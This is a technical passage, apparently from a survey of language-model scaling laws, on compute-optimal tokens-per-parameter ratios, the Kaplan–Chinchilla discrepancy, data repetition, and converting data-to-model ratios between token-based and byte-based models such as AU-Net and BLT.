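Suppose the best model size grows as C^a. Since C = 6ND, the best amount of data grows as C^(1−a), and the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes as C^(1−2a). This ratio stays constant only if a = 0.5. The table shows what published estimates of a imply when compute rises from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOPs. The *DeepSeek LLM* estimate measures model size in FLOPs per token instead of parameters.

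| Estimate | a | Change in the best ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | falls by a factor of 200 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | 0.50 | none |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, runs of equal compute | 0.49 | rises by a factor of 1.3 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | 0.46 | rises by a factor of 2.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted formula | 0.513 | falls by a factor of 1.3 |
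| *DeepSeek LLM* | 0.524 | falls by a factor of 1.75 |

The estimate from Kaplan and colleagues is the outlier. It implies that with ten times as much compute, the model should be more than five times as large but trained on less than twice as much data. The other estimates all imply a ratio that is constant or changes slowly.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then removed its causes one at a time. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and estimated the best model size at a series of compute budgets. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the last row returns to a learning rate without decay.

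| Change to the set-up | a | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original set-up | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The first row should be compared with 0.88, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues found before correcting for batch size. The correction lowered it to 0.73.

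All three main causes distort the results for small models most. Leaving out the output layer understates the compute of the smallest models by about 90%. The original warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens at every model size, so small models needed extra data to finish it. With a batch of about half a million tokens, a small compute-optimal model received only a few hundred updates. The last two problems made small compute budgets appear to need more data than they did, which exaggerated how fast model size should grow with compute.

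The fixed schedule length, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, mattered little. Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the final set-up gave an exponent of 0.50 without any decay.

Parameter counting may account for more of the gap than these experiments suggest. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) rewrote Hoffmann and colleagues' formula without embedding parameters and applied it to models as small as those in the older study. The exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters, and found an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings.

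In Porian and colleagues' sequence of corrections, counting accounts for 0.13 of the exponent's total drop of 0.34. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's result, because their analysis covers models with fewer than a thousand parameters outside the embeddings, where the choice of what to count matters far more. The size of each step also depends on the order of the corrections. Either way, careful accounting brings the exponent close to 0.5.

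Miscounting parameters does harm mainly when the error is proportionally different for small and large models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found that the model sizes published by Hoffmann and colleagues differ by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula, yet the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter under three ways of counting. Multiplying every count by the same factor shifts the best ratio without making it depend on compute. Subtracting the same number from every count, which is roughly what leaving out embeddings does, makes the best ratio appear to fall as compute grows.

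### A slowly falling ratio

*DeepSeek LLM* gives fitted formulas for the best model size, in FLOPs per token, and the best amount of data. Dividing the second by the first gives the best data-to-model ratio:

γ ≈ 34 × C^(−0.0486)

This ratio is 3.6 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 2.1 at 10²⁵, or roughly 22 and 12 tokens per parameter. Formulas of the same kind in *InfoLaw* (2026) give γ ≈ 270 × C^(−0.089), which falls faster, from 4.5 to 1.6 over the same range.

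Part of the difference between studies may come from their training text. Besiroglu and colleagues note that the DeepSeek team found that the best split depends on data quality, with fewer tokens per parameter needed when the text is better. If so, filtering a corpus better also changes its best ratio.

But the evidence for a downward drift is weak. The DeepSeek exponent is within one standard error of the refitted 0.513, which is consistent with 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of the opposite trend at their largest budgets, where the best model size grew more slowly than a power law predicts.

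A forecaster who believes the best ratio drifts with compute can hold the degree of over-training constant instead of the ratio. *InfoLaw* divides a run's ratio by the best ratio for its compute, then trains larger models at the same multiple. With its constants, a ladder at ten times the best ratio would have a γ of about 45 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 30 at 10²².

### What it costs to miss the best ratio

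The choice between these fits matters little for moderate errors. At 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, the compute used for Gopher, the refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues puts the optimum at 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The predicted loss is 1.974 nats, of which 0.157 is reducible. The table shows what happens when the same compute is spent on smaller models with more data. The last column gives the extra compute a run at each ratio would need to match the optimum's loss.

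| Ratio, relative to the best | Parameters | Tokens | Rise in reducible loss | Rise in total loss | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 51 billion | 1.9 trillion | 0.8% | 0.06% | 4% |
| 4 times | 36 billion | 2.7 trillion | 3.1% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 10 times | 23 billion | 4.2 trillion | 8.5% | 0.7% | 58% |
| 100 times | 7.2 billion | 13 trillion | 35% | 2.8% | 440% |

A ratio that is too low by a factor of two or ten carries almost the same penalty as one that is too high by the same factor. Near the optimum, making the model slightly smaller hurts about as much as the extra data helps, so small errors do little harm. The penalty grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the error, so it is about eleven times as large for a tenfold error as for a twofold one.

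By the same formula, a developer who kept γ at 3.6 when the true optimum had fallen to 2.1 would add about 0.5% to the reducible loss. The convenience of a constant ratio is easily worth that. A constant ratio would be harder to justify if the optimum drifted 200-fold, as the exponent of Kaplan and colleagues implies.

The figures for large errors in the ratio are less reliable, because the formula was off by several percent at unbalanced ratios in Videau and colleagues' tests, which is more than most of the total-loss penalties in the table. At very low ratios, the true penalty may be much higher than the formula suggests. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five of the runs they recovered because the formula fitted them so badly. These runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of their losses were up to 70% above those of other runs with similar compute.

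### Why developers train far past the optimum

The usual reason to train with a ratio above the best one is that the resulting smaller model takes less compute to run. In the example above, a model with 29 billion parameters could match the 72-billion-parameter one if it trained on 5.25 trillion tokens, about ten times the best ratio. Training it would take 58% more compute, or an extra 3.3 × 10²³ FLOPs. But generating or reading a token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter, so the smaller model saves 87 billion FLOPs per token. After about 4 trillion tokens of use, the savings equal the extra training compute.

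The compute-optimal ratio ignores the saving from running a smaller model. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) calls inference (running a trained model) the dominant expense of deploying large models. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) cites training sets 44 to 93 times as large as the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. Both also show that parameter count is an imperfect guide to running costs, since a smaller model with a different shape can be slower than a larger one.

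Ratios used in practice span three orders of magnitude. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives 1 to 2 tokens per parameter for GPT-3 and Gopher and about 1,900 for Llama 3 8B. Among the runs discussed earlier, Marin's 25-billion-parameter model used 24 tokens per parameter, Celerity used at most 234, and Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 used 625 per active parameter.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open sparse model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters. Its data-to-model ratio is almost six times as high when calculated with active parameters as with total parameters. The model also went through several training stages after the main one, so the token count depends on which stages are included.

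Developers also depart from a constant ratio because they prepare one corpus and use it for every model size. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes a family of models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and a training corpus of 18 trillion tokens. If every model saw the whole corpus once, the ratio ranged from 36,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model to about 560 for the largest. Another family in the same study trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, which makes it easier to study the effect of model size alone.

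For some recent models, the ratio is not well defined. The three Ministral 3 models, with 3 billion, 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, were made by repeatedly pruning a 24-billion-parameter model and training the smaller models to imitate it. Counting only the tokens used in that training would ignore what the smaller models inherited from the larger one.

### When the text runs out

A constant ratio requires more text as models grow. Once developers run out of new text, they have to repeat the text they have. Each full pass through it is called an epoch.

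Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost of doing so with models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, excluding embeddings. They trained them for 1 to 16 epochs at 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, counting repeated tokens each time. They then compared each repeated run with a run of the same length on fresh text. The added loss, in bits per byte, was about

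0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (epochs − 1) × parameters ÷ unique tokens

with embeddings included in the parameters. Repetition therefore costs more when the model is large relative to its supply of unique text. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300.

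Under this formula, a forecast based on small fixed-ratio runs with little repetition would be too optimistic for larger models that repeat the same data more. Suppose a developer has 1 billion unique tokens and trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters needs two epochs, and the repetition adds about 0.002 bits per byte to the loss. A model with 400 million parameters needs eight epochs, which add about 0.06, so its loss lies above the line through the smaller models' losses. If the unique text grew with the models instead, so that every model took four epochs, the formula would add the same 0.012 bits per byte at every size, and the curve would still be a power law with a slightly higher floor.

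Repeating text hardly changes the best ratio at first. Chai and Xiong calculated the best way to spend compute on a fixed supply of text, counting repeated tokens as data. As compute grew, model size and the number of epochs grew together, and the ratio stayed between 16 and 24 tokens per parameter, compared with about 25 for fresh text. With 0.5 billion unique tokens, the predicted loss stopped improving at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and neither a larger model nor more epochs lowered it further within the range they tested.

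Lovelace and colleagues also fitted a law that penalises repetition, but theirs recommends larger models and fewer epochs once compute is high enough. They tested this by training the models that competing laws recommended for 500 million unique tokens. The table gives the results; lower perplexity is better.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Law | Parameters | Epochs | Tokens per parameter | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
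| 10¹⁹ | Ignores the cost of repetition | 390 million | 8 | 10 | 18.95 |
| 10¹⁹ | Penalises repetition | 700 million | 5 | 3.6 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Ignores the cost of repetition | 700 million | 10 | 7 | 20.44 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Penalises repetition | 2.2 billion | 3 | 0.7 | 17.73 |

Doubling the compute worsened the result under the first law and improved it under the second. The best run had less than one token per parameter, far below the range Chai and Xiong predicted. It also kept improving at budgets well past the point where their loss stopped falling.

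The studies used different optimizers, and the model that did best here is much larger than any in Chai and Xiong's main grid. Training settings probably matter too, since Lovelace and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced the repetition penalty by about 70%. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that existing advice for limited data is suboptimal because it keeps such settings fixed across scales. Treating any one ratio as the best for heavily repeated text would therefore be premature.

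The studies do agree that enough repetition can raise the loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that too many epochs raised the loss of 300-million-parameter models trained on 200 million unique tokens. Chai and Xiong found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. An influential earlier formula, from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, treats repeated text as a smaller amount of fresh text, so it never predicts that more epochs will raise the loss.

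### Whether the power law weakens at very high ratios

*Sub-Scaling Laws* (2025) reports diminishing returns from over-training at ratios between 50 and 1,700 tokens per parameter. The usual scaling formula already predicts diminishing returns, so this result need not mean that the scaling law has failed. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula predicts that doubling the data for a model with 8 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.037 nats at 20 tokens per parameter but by only 0.007 at 1,900.

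Prediction at a fixed high ratio would really fail if the line bent as models grew. The tests described earlier show little sign of this up to about 640 tokens per parameter. In that range, the parallel lines of Gadre and colleagues and the forecast for MAI-Base-2 both held up well. There is much less evidence at ratios in the thousands.

The assumption that the terms for model size and data simply add does fail at the extremes. Videau and colleagues used a public grid of runs to estimate how the benefit of more data changes with model size. It would not change if the terms added, but they found that increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. A small, heavily over-trained model therefore gets less from extra data than a larger model would. This affects comparisons between ratios much more than forecasts at a fixed ratio.

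### How well experiments can locate the optimum

The best ratio is hard to measure because loss changes so little near it. In the example at Gopher's compute, doubling the ratio raises the loss by only 0.0012 nats. Small errors in the measured losses or the fitted formula can therefore change the estimated best ratio a lot.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the original study had fewer than 500. The 80% interval that Besiroglu and colleagues found is about 0.05 wide. Over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, the two ends of that interval imply best data-to-model ratios that differ by a factor of about three.

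The choice of runs adds further uncertainty. Kricheli and colleagues fitted the same formula to two sets of small models trained on Wikipedia. One set, with 12 low ratios, implied that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.36, while the other, a grid, implied C^0.68. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the best ratio would rise by a factor of 3.6 under the first fit and fall by a factor of 5.2 under the second. Neither exponent should be taken at face value, because the models were very small and the fit to the grid gave an irreducible loss of zero. Kricheli and colleagues also checked whether the ratios in 24 published sets of runs varied enough to separate the effects of model size and data. Only 11 sets passed, though most of the others came close.

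*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that fitted constants nearly always depend on which range of runs the fit includes, and notes that confidence intervals should reflect this. The predicted best ratio also depends on the form of the law. In *Skaling*, the gap between the best ratios predicted by the additive and coupled laws grows with compute, reaching a factor of 100 at the compute of the largest current models. The coupled law followed the measured optimum more closely where measurements existed, but neither prediction has been tested at that scale. An error of that size would waste a lot of compute, unlike the small errors in the table above.

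Even a precise estimate of the best ratio would apply only to the text used to measure the loss. *(Mis)Fitting* warns that the best ratio for the same models can change with the evaluation, so a ratio chosen for web text may not be best for code or mathematics.

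## Converting the ratio between bytes and tokens

Comparing token-based models with byte-based ones requires converting the data-to-model ratio, γ = U ÷ F, from one unit to the other. Videau and colleagues state all their ratios in Llama 3 tokens, even for AU-Net models, which read bytes and have no tokenizer. Their conversion uses the square of k, the average number of bytes per token:

γ_byte = k² × γ_token

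The measured value of k on DCLM, a collection of mostly English web text, is about 4.56, so k² is about 20.79. The rule assumes that the byte model and the token model spend the same compute on the same text. An ordinary byte-level transformer usually doesn't meet this assumption, and the right factor for it is closer to k.

### Where the square comes from

One factor of k comes from the amount of data. A text of U tokens contains kU bytes, so counting in bytes makes the top of the fraction k times larger. The other comes from the model size. The total compute of a run is the same however one counts the text, and dividing it among k times as many units leaves 1/k as much for each. The bottom of the fraction is then F ÷ k, which gives

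γ_byte = kU ÷ (F ÷ k) = k² × (U ÷ F) = k² × γ_token

For example, Videau and colleagues trained a token-based transformer on 60 billion tokens, with an F of about 11 billion FLOPs per token. The table shows this run in both units.

| | In tokens | In bytes | Bytes ÷ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training units | 60 billion | 273.6 billion | 4.56 |
| FLOPs per unit (F) | 11 billion | 2.41 billion | 1 ÷ 4.56 |
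| Total compute (C) | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| γ | 5.45 | 113.4 | 20.79 |

For a single run, the rule is only a change of unit and always holds. For two different models, it holds only if they spend the same compute on the same text. An experimenter can make sure of this by giving both models the same compute budget and setting the byte model's γ to k² times the token model's. Compute and γ together fix the run, as shown earlier, so the byte model gets

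U_byte = √(k² × γ_token × C) = k × U_token

F_byte = √(C ÷ (k² × γ_token)) = F_token ÷ k

The first line means that both models train on the same text, and the second means that they use the same number of FLOPs per byte. With a budget of 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and a γ of 113.4, the formulas give the 273.6 billion bytes and 2.41 billion FLOPs per byte in the table.

Using the wrong factor would spoil the comparison. If the experimenter kept the budget but multiplied γ by k instead of k², the byte model would train on 47% as much text and use 2.1 times as many FLOPs per byte. With no conversion, it would train on 22% as much text.

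### Byte models with the same number of parameters

The simplest byte model is an ordinary transformer with a vocabulary of 256 byte values. If it has the same layers as a token-based model, it uses each weight once per byte instead of once per token, so its FLOPs per byte are about equal to the token-based model's FLOPs per token. A text contains k times as many bytes as tokens, so the byte model needs about k times as much compute to process it, and its γ is larger by a factor of k.

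In *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained such a pair, each with 1.28 billion parameters in its layers. They give F as 8.18 billion FLOPs per token and 8.81 billion per byte. These are close because two differences nearly cancel. The byte model has almost no output layer, which saves 1.57 billion FLOPs per unit. But it needs 9,216 positions to cover the text of 2,048 tokens, and attention over the longer sequence adds 2.20 billion. With their k of 4.5, the byte model uses 4.85 times as much compute on the same text, and its γ is 4.2 times the token model's.

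Both values of F are somewhat too low because the team's formula includes only two of the three weight matrices in each feed-forward block. With all three, F is 9.9 billion per token and 10.5 billion per byte. The per-token figure matches what Videau and colleagues list for a network with the same dimensions. The correction lowers the compute multiple in the comparison only from 4.85 to 4.79.

Longer contexts raise the multiple further above k. Videau and colleagues compared AU-Net with a plain byte-level transformer that had the same width as their token-based model and read the same text but used roughly six times as much compute. Attention probably explains most of the excess over 4.56. The token model's context of 4,096 tokens corresponds to about 18,700 bytes, and attention over that many positions would raise F to about 13 billion FLOPs per byte.

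One formula covers all these cases. If the byte model spends m times as much compute as the token model on the same text, then

γ_byte = (k² ÷ m) × γ_token

When m is 1, the factor is k², and when m is k, the factor is k.

*The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, contains an example of each. It compares a token-based model with two byte models, one matched to it in compute and the other in non-embedding parameters. The table uses the estimate F = 6N, which leaves out attention. Attention adds more compute to the byte models than to the token-based model. The last column is the average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

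| Model | Parameters | Training data | Compute | γ | Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 717 million | 45 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 10.5 | | 46.2% |
| Bytes, equal compute | 180 million | 188 billion bytes | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 174 | 16.6 | 41.7% |
| Bytes, equal parameters | 717 million | 188 billion bytes | 8.1 × 10²⁰ | 43.7 | 4.2 | 44.2% |

The data sizes imply 4.18 bytes per token, so k² is 17.5, close to the factor of 16.6 for the model with equal compute. The byte model with equal parameters is closer to the token model's accuracy, but it used about four times the compute. Comparing models at equal parameters can be useful, for instance when memory is the main constraint, but it does not show which model uses compute more efficiently.

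### Tokens per parameter and bytes per parameter

The simpler ratio, tokens per parameter, needs only one factor of k. The amount of text appears in it once, and the parameter count does not depend on the unit of text:

ρ = B ÷ N = kD ÷ N = k × r

At 4.56 bytes per token, 20 tokens per parameter is about 91 bytes per parameter. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, use ρ as their main ratio and approximate training compute as 6NB ÷ k. The compute per byte is then 6N ÷ k, which links ρ to the other ratio:

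γ_byte = B ÷ (6N ÷ k) = k × ρ ÷ 6

For 91 bytes per parameter, this gives a γ of about 69 in bytes, which matches the token γ of 3.33 multiplied by 20.79. The next table lists all three conversions, starting from 20 tokens per parameter.

| Conversion | Factor | Result at k = 4.56 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter to bytes per parameter | k | 20 becomes 91 | Same text and same parameter count |
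| γ in tokens to γ in bytes, equal compute | k² | 3.3 becomes 69 | Same text and same total compute |
| γ in tokens to γ in bytes, equal FLOPs per unit | k | 3.3 becomes 15 | Same text, with k times as much compute for the byte model |

### Models that shorten the sequence internally

AU-Net can match a token-based model's compute because most of its layers run only once per word or group of words. Its FLOPs per byte are

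F_byte = F₁ ÷ k₁ + F₂ ÷ k₂ + …

where F₁ is the FLOPs that the first stage spends on one position and k₁ is its contraction factor, the average number of bytes per position. For the byte stage, the contraction factor is 1.

Suppose the byte stage uses 0.1 billion FLOPs on each byte, the word stage uses 8.5 billion on each word, and a word averages 5 bytes including its space. The total is 0.1 + 8.5 ÷ 5 = 1.8 billion FLOPs per byte. A third stage that used 5 billion FLOPs on each pair of words would add only 0.5 billion per byte. The contraction factors describe how the model divides up its own input and are separate from the k in the conversion rule, which is a property of the comparison model's tokenizer.

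Staged models use the same compute per byte as a token-based model only if they are designed to. The transformer in the worked example spends 2.41 billion FLOPs per byte. Videau and colleagues list 1.8 billion for the two-stage AU-Net of the same main width, 2.3 billion for the three-stage version and 2.8 billion for the four-stage one. On the same text, their γ in bytes would be about 28, 22 and 18 times the transformer's γ in tokens, respectively. The k² rule is therefore accurate to about 5% for the three-stage model, but too low by a quarter for the two-stage model and too high by a sixth for the four-stage one.

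The same accounting applies to the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which groups bytes into patches and starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. In *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) divide the FLOPs of its large central network by the average patch length, then add the FLOPs of two small networks that run on every byte and of the layers that connect them to the central network.

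Models with the same γ can differ in bytes per parameter. Pagnoni and colleagues list a token-based model with 3.9 billion parameters and a BLT with 6.6 billion, both excluding embeddings, that use the same number of FLOPs per byte. The BLT can be 1.7 times as large because its patches average 8 bytes, while the tokens average 4.4. If both models read the same text, their γ in bytes is equal, but the token-based model has 1.7 times as many bytes per parameter.

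Patch length also affects γ when the compute budget is fixed. In another comparison, Pagnoni and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter BLT models with the same compute. The model with 4.5-byte patches processed 4.5 trillion bytes, and the one with 6.1-byte patches processed 6 trillion. Since γ equals U² ÷ C, processing a third more text with the same compute makes γ about 1.8 times as high.

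### When training units are not bytes of text

The conversion is harder when some of a byte model's input is not text. Marathe and colleagues studied distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger one. Their larger model used tokens, so to convert its probabilities to bytes exactly, they added a marker to the byte sequence at the end of every token. A token's worth of text then takes 5.5 units instead of 4.5. The table uses their published values of F and compares γ on the same text.

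| Model | Units per token of text | FLOPs per unit | FLOPs per token of text | γ relative to the token model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 8.18 billion | 8.18 billion | 1 |
| Bytes | 4.5 | 8.81 billion | 39.65 billion | 4.2 |
| Bytes with markers | 5.5 | 9.44 billion | 51.92 billion | 4.8, or 3.2 without counting markers |

The markers raise the compute for the same text by 31%. They add 22% to the number of positions, and each position takes 7% more compute because the sequences are longer.

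The last row has two values of γ because one counts the markers as training data and the other doesn't. Both values describe the same run in different units, so by the k² rule they differ by a factor of (5.5 ÷ 4.5)², or 1.49. Counting the markers also changes how much data a model appears to need. Marathe and colleagues estimate that the distilled model with markers would need 6.70 trillion units to match the best accuracy they predict for the distilled token model, but only 5.48 trillion of those units are bytes of text.

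Padding also makes the number of positions processed only a rough measure of the amount of text read. The team padded short byte sequences and cut off long ones to make them all the same length.

Some training methods do the opposite and fit several bytes into one position. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) average the representations of four consecutive bytes during the first 30% of training and have the model predict the next four bytes together. Over the whole run, the model reads an average of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 = 1.9 bytes per position, so a γ based on bytes of text is 1.9², or about 3.6, times one based on positions. Wang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by calculating compute from the number of positions and measuring data in source bytes.

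### How much k varies

The value of 4.56 applies to one tokenizer on one collection of text. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) found that tokenizers trained on more code compress code better, and those trained on more multilingual text compress other languages better. A tokenizer's k therefore varies with the kind of text.

Even for English, published values for the Llama 3 tokenizer differ slightly. Limisiewicz and colleagues report 4.57 on DCLM, Lee and colleagues report 4.36, and Pagnoni and colleagues report 4.4 on Llama 2's training data and about 4.5 on a different mixture. The differences are much larger for other kinds of text, as the next table shows with values for the same tokenizer from *TokAlign++* (2026).

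| Text | k | k² |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.60 | 21.2 |
| Python code | 4.13 | 17.1 |
| ActionScript code | 3.97 | 15.8 |
| Chinese | 3.24 | 10.5 |
| Mathematics papers | 2.78 | 7.7 |

Squaring k roughly doubles any small percentage error in it. Using 4.56 when the true value is 4.4 overstates k by 3.6% and k² by 7.4%. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that tokenizers compress essays about 25% more than technical text, and increasing k by 25% increases k² by 56%.

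An error of a few percent in k does little harm. If a developer uses the same wrong k for every model in a ladder, the byte models still share one ratio, so their losses can still lie on a smooth curve. The error affects only the comparison with token-based models, and small differences in the ratio hardly change the loss. But the conversion for English web text would be badly wrong for mathematics papers. At equal compute, the byte model would train on 1.64 times as much text as the token model, and its γ would be 2.7 times the intended value.

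For a mixed corpus, k is the total number of bytes divided by the total number of tokens. Averaging the values for each source overstates k. If half the bytes are English at 4.60 bytes per token and half are mathematics at 2.78, the true k is 3.47, while the simple average is 3.69, which would overstate k² by 13%.

A single study can also use inconsistent values of k. Lee and colleagues list 3.74 bytes per token for the Llama 2 tokenizer, which they use in their main experiments. But their training sets of 45 billion tokens and 188 billion bytes imply 4.18, and their contexts of 1,792 tokens and 8,192 bytes imply 4.57. If 3.74 is right for their training text, the byte models were trained on about 12% more text than the token model, although Lee and colleagues describe the data volumes as equal.

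The number of bytes needed to express the same content also varies by language. Limisiewicz and colleagues compared translations of the same sentences and found that Russian takes 2.0 times as many bytes as English and Hindi 2.6 times. They also created an artificial version of English with twice as many bytes by inserting meaningless ones. If a tokenizer still divided this text into the same number of tokens, k would double and k² would quadruple, although the content would be unchanged.

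## A fixed ratio in use: the AU-Net byte models

Videau and colleagues at Meta compared AU-Net, their byte-reading model, with an ordinary token-based transformer, holding γ at 10 across a thousandfold range of compute. Their study shows how a ratio that is constant under one count of FLOPs can drift under another.

### How AU-Net reads text

AU-Net's first stage is a small, narrow transformer that runs on every byte and attends only to a limited window of recent bytes. At the end of each word, the model passes that position's vector (a list of numbers that summarises the text so far) to a wider second stage, which runs once per word. AU-Net 2 has only these two stages. AU-Net 3 adds a third that runs once every two words, and AU-Net 4 adds a fourth that runs once every four words.

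To return to bytes, the model then copies each coarse vector to every position in the following segment, transforms each copy according to its position, and combines the copies with the finer vectors from the earlier stage. The vector for one word therefore helps predict the bytes of the next word, and the deeper stages have to predict several words ahead.

In the 1.3-billion-parameter AU-Net 2, the byte stage has 3 layers of width 512 and the word stage has 25 layers of width 2,048. A fixed rule, based mainly on spaces, determines where words end. The rule suits English but not Chinese. On a Chinese version of MMLU, a larger AU-Net 2 scored 28.0%, compared with 33.0% for the token-based model.

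### Batch size and learning rate from compute alone

For the scaling study, the team trained 12 sizes each of the token-based baseline, AU-Net 2 and AU-Net 3, with compute budgets from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. Each run needed a suitable batch size and learning rate, and searching for them at the largest sizes would have taken too much compute.

In general, the best settings depend on both model size and data. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, tuned models with 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters, including embeddings, and fitted

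best batch size ∝ N^0.145 × D^0.460

best learning rate ∝ N^(−0.417) × D^0.0862

At a fixed ratio, model size N and data D both grow as the square root of compute C, so the exponent in C for batch size or learning rate is half the sum of its exponents in N and D. The best batch size then grows as C^0.30 and the best learning rate falls as C^(−0.17). A developer who fixes the ratio needs to fit these two settings against only one variable, compute.

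Videau and colleagues did this with six small versions of each architecture, with 25 million to 500 million parameters. They tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate, kept those within 1% of the lowest loss, and fitted power laws to them:

| | Batch size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token-based baseline | 29.9 × C^0.231 tokens | 19.3 × C^(−0.177) |
| AU-Net | 0.66 × C^0.321 bytes | 6.6 × C^(−0.176) |

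The learning rates fall at almost the same speed, but AU-Net's is about a third of the baseline's. The batch-size formulas differ in both constant and exponent. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, they give 732,000 tokens for the baseline, or 3.3 million bytes of text, and only 0.83 million bytes for AU-Net. At 10²² FLOPs, they give 16.5 million bytes for the baseline and 7.6 million for AU-Net. Multiplying the baseline's batch size by k would therefore give AU-Net batches that are much too large, which the team suspects would make training unstable. The learning rate and batch size have to be tuned again for a byte model, although the data-to-model ratio can be converted from tokens to bytes by algebra.

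The next table compares the exponents with those from other studies, converted to compute at a fixed ratio.

| Study | Batch size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Porian and colleagues | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| *Predictable Scale* | 0.29 | −0.20 |
| *Power Lines* | 0.19 | not fitted |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 0.30 | −0.17 |
| Videau and colleagues, tokens | 0.23 | −0.18 |
| Videau and colleagues, AU-Net | 0.32 | −0.18 |

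The studies agree fairly well on the learning rate but much less on the batch size. The disagreement may matter little, since Videau and colleagues found that many combinations of batch size and learning rate worked about equally well as long as the two rose together.

A formula that predicts the best batch size or learning rate from compute alone is valid only for the data-to-model ratio at which it was tuned. Under Ajroldi and colleagues' formulas, quadrupling the ratio at the same compute raises the best batch size by 24% and the best learning rate by 42%. If the ratio changed from one model size to the next, a scaling ladder would need either formulas in two variables or a separate search at each size.

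### Recalculating the ratios

The appendix to *From Bytes to Ideas* lists the batch size, number of steps and FLOPs per unit of every scaling run, so γ can be checked:

γ = units per step × steps ÷ FLOPs per unit

The smallest AU-Net 2 processed 868,352 bytes per step for 56,240 steps, or 48.8 billion bytes in all. Dividing by 0.24 billion FLOPs per byte gives a γ of about 203 in bytes, or 9.8 in tokens by the k² rule. All 24 AU-Net runs have a γ between 9.8 and 10.3 in tokens, and rounding in the listed FLOPs can explain the spread.

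The baseline's smallest model was trained on 10.8 billion tokens with a listed F of 1.9 billion FLOPs per token, which gives a γ of only 5.7. The listed F includes the output layer for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, but the team's formula for F excludes that layer. The table shows results with and without the output layer, using F recalculated from the published dimensions to avoid rounding errors. Parameter counts exclude embeddings.

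| Budget label | Baseline parameters | Output layer's share of F | γ with output layer | γ without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 154 million | 42% | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 579 million | 25% | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.5 billion | 15% | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| 10²² | 5.3 billion | 7% | 9.3 | 10.0 |

The team evidently held γ at 10 by its own formula, but the ratio drifts by a factor of 1.6 when all the arithmetic is counted. Similarly, tokens per parameter is nearly constant without embeddings, at 70 for the smallest model and 63 for the largest, but rises from 26 to 54 with both embedding tables included.

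The formulas for batch size and learning rate also use compute without the output layer. The smallest baseline had a learning rate of 0.00815, which matches the formula at 1.16 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the model's compute without that layer. At its full compute of 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the formula would give 0.0074.

AU-Net hardly has this problem, because its output layer scores only a few hundred byte values.

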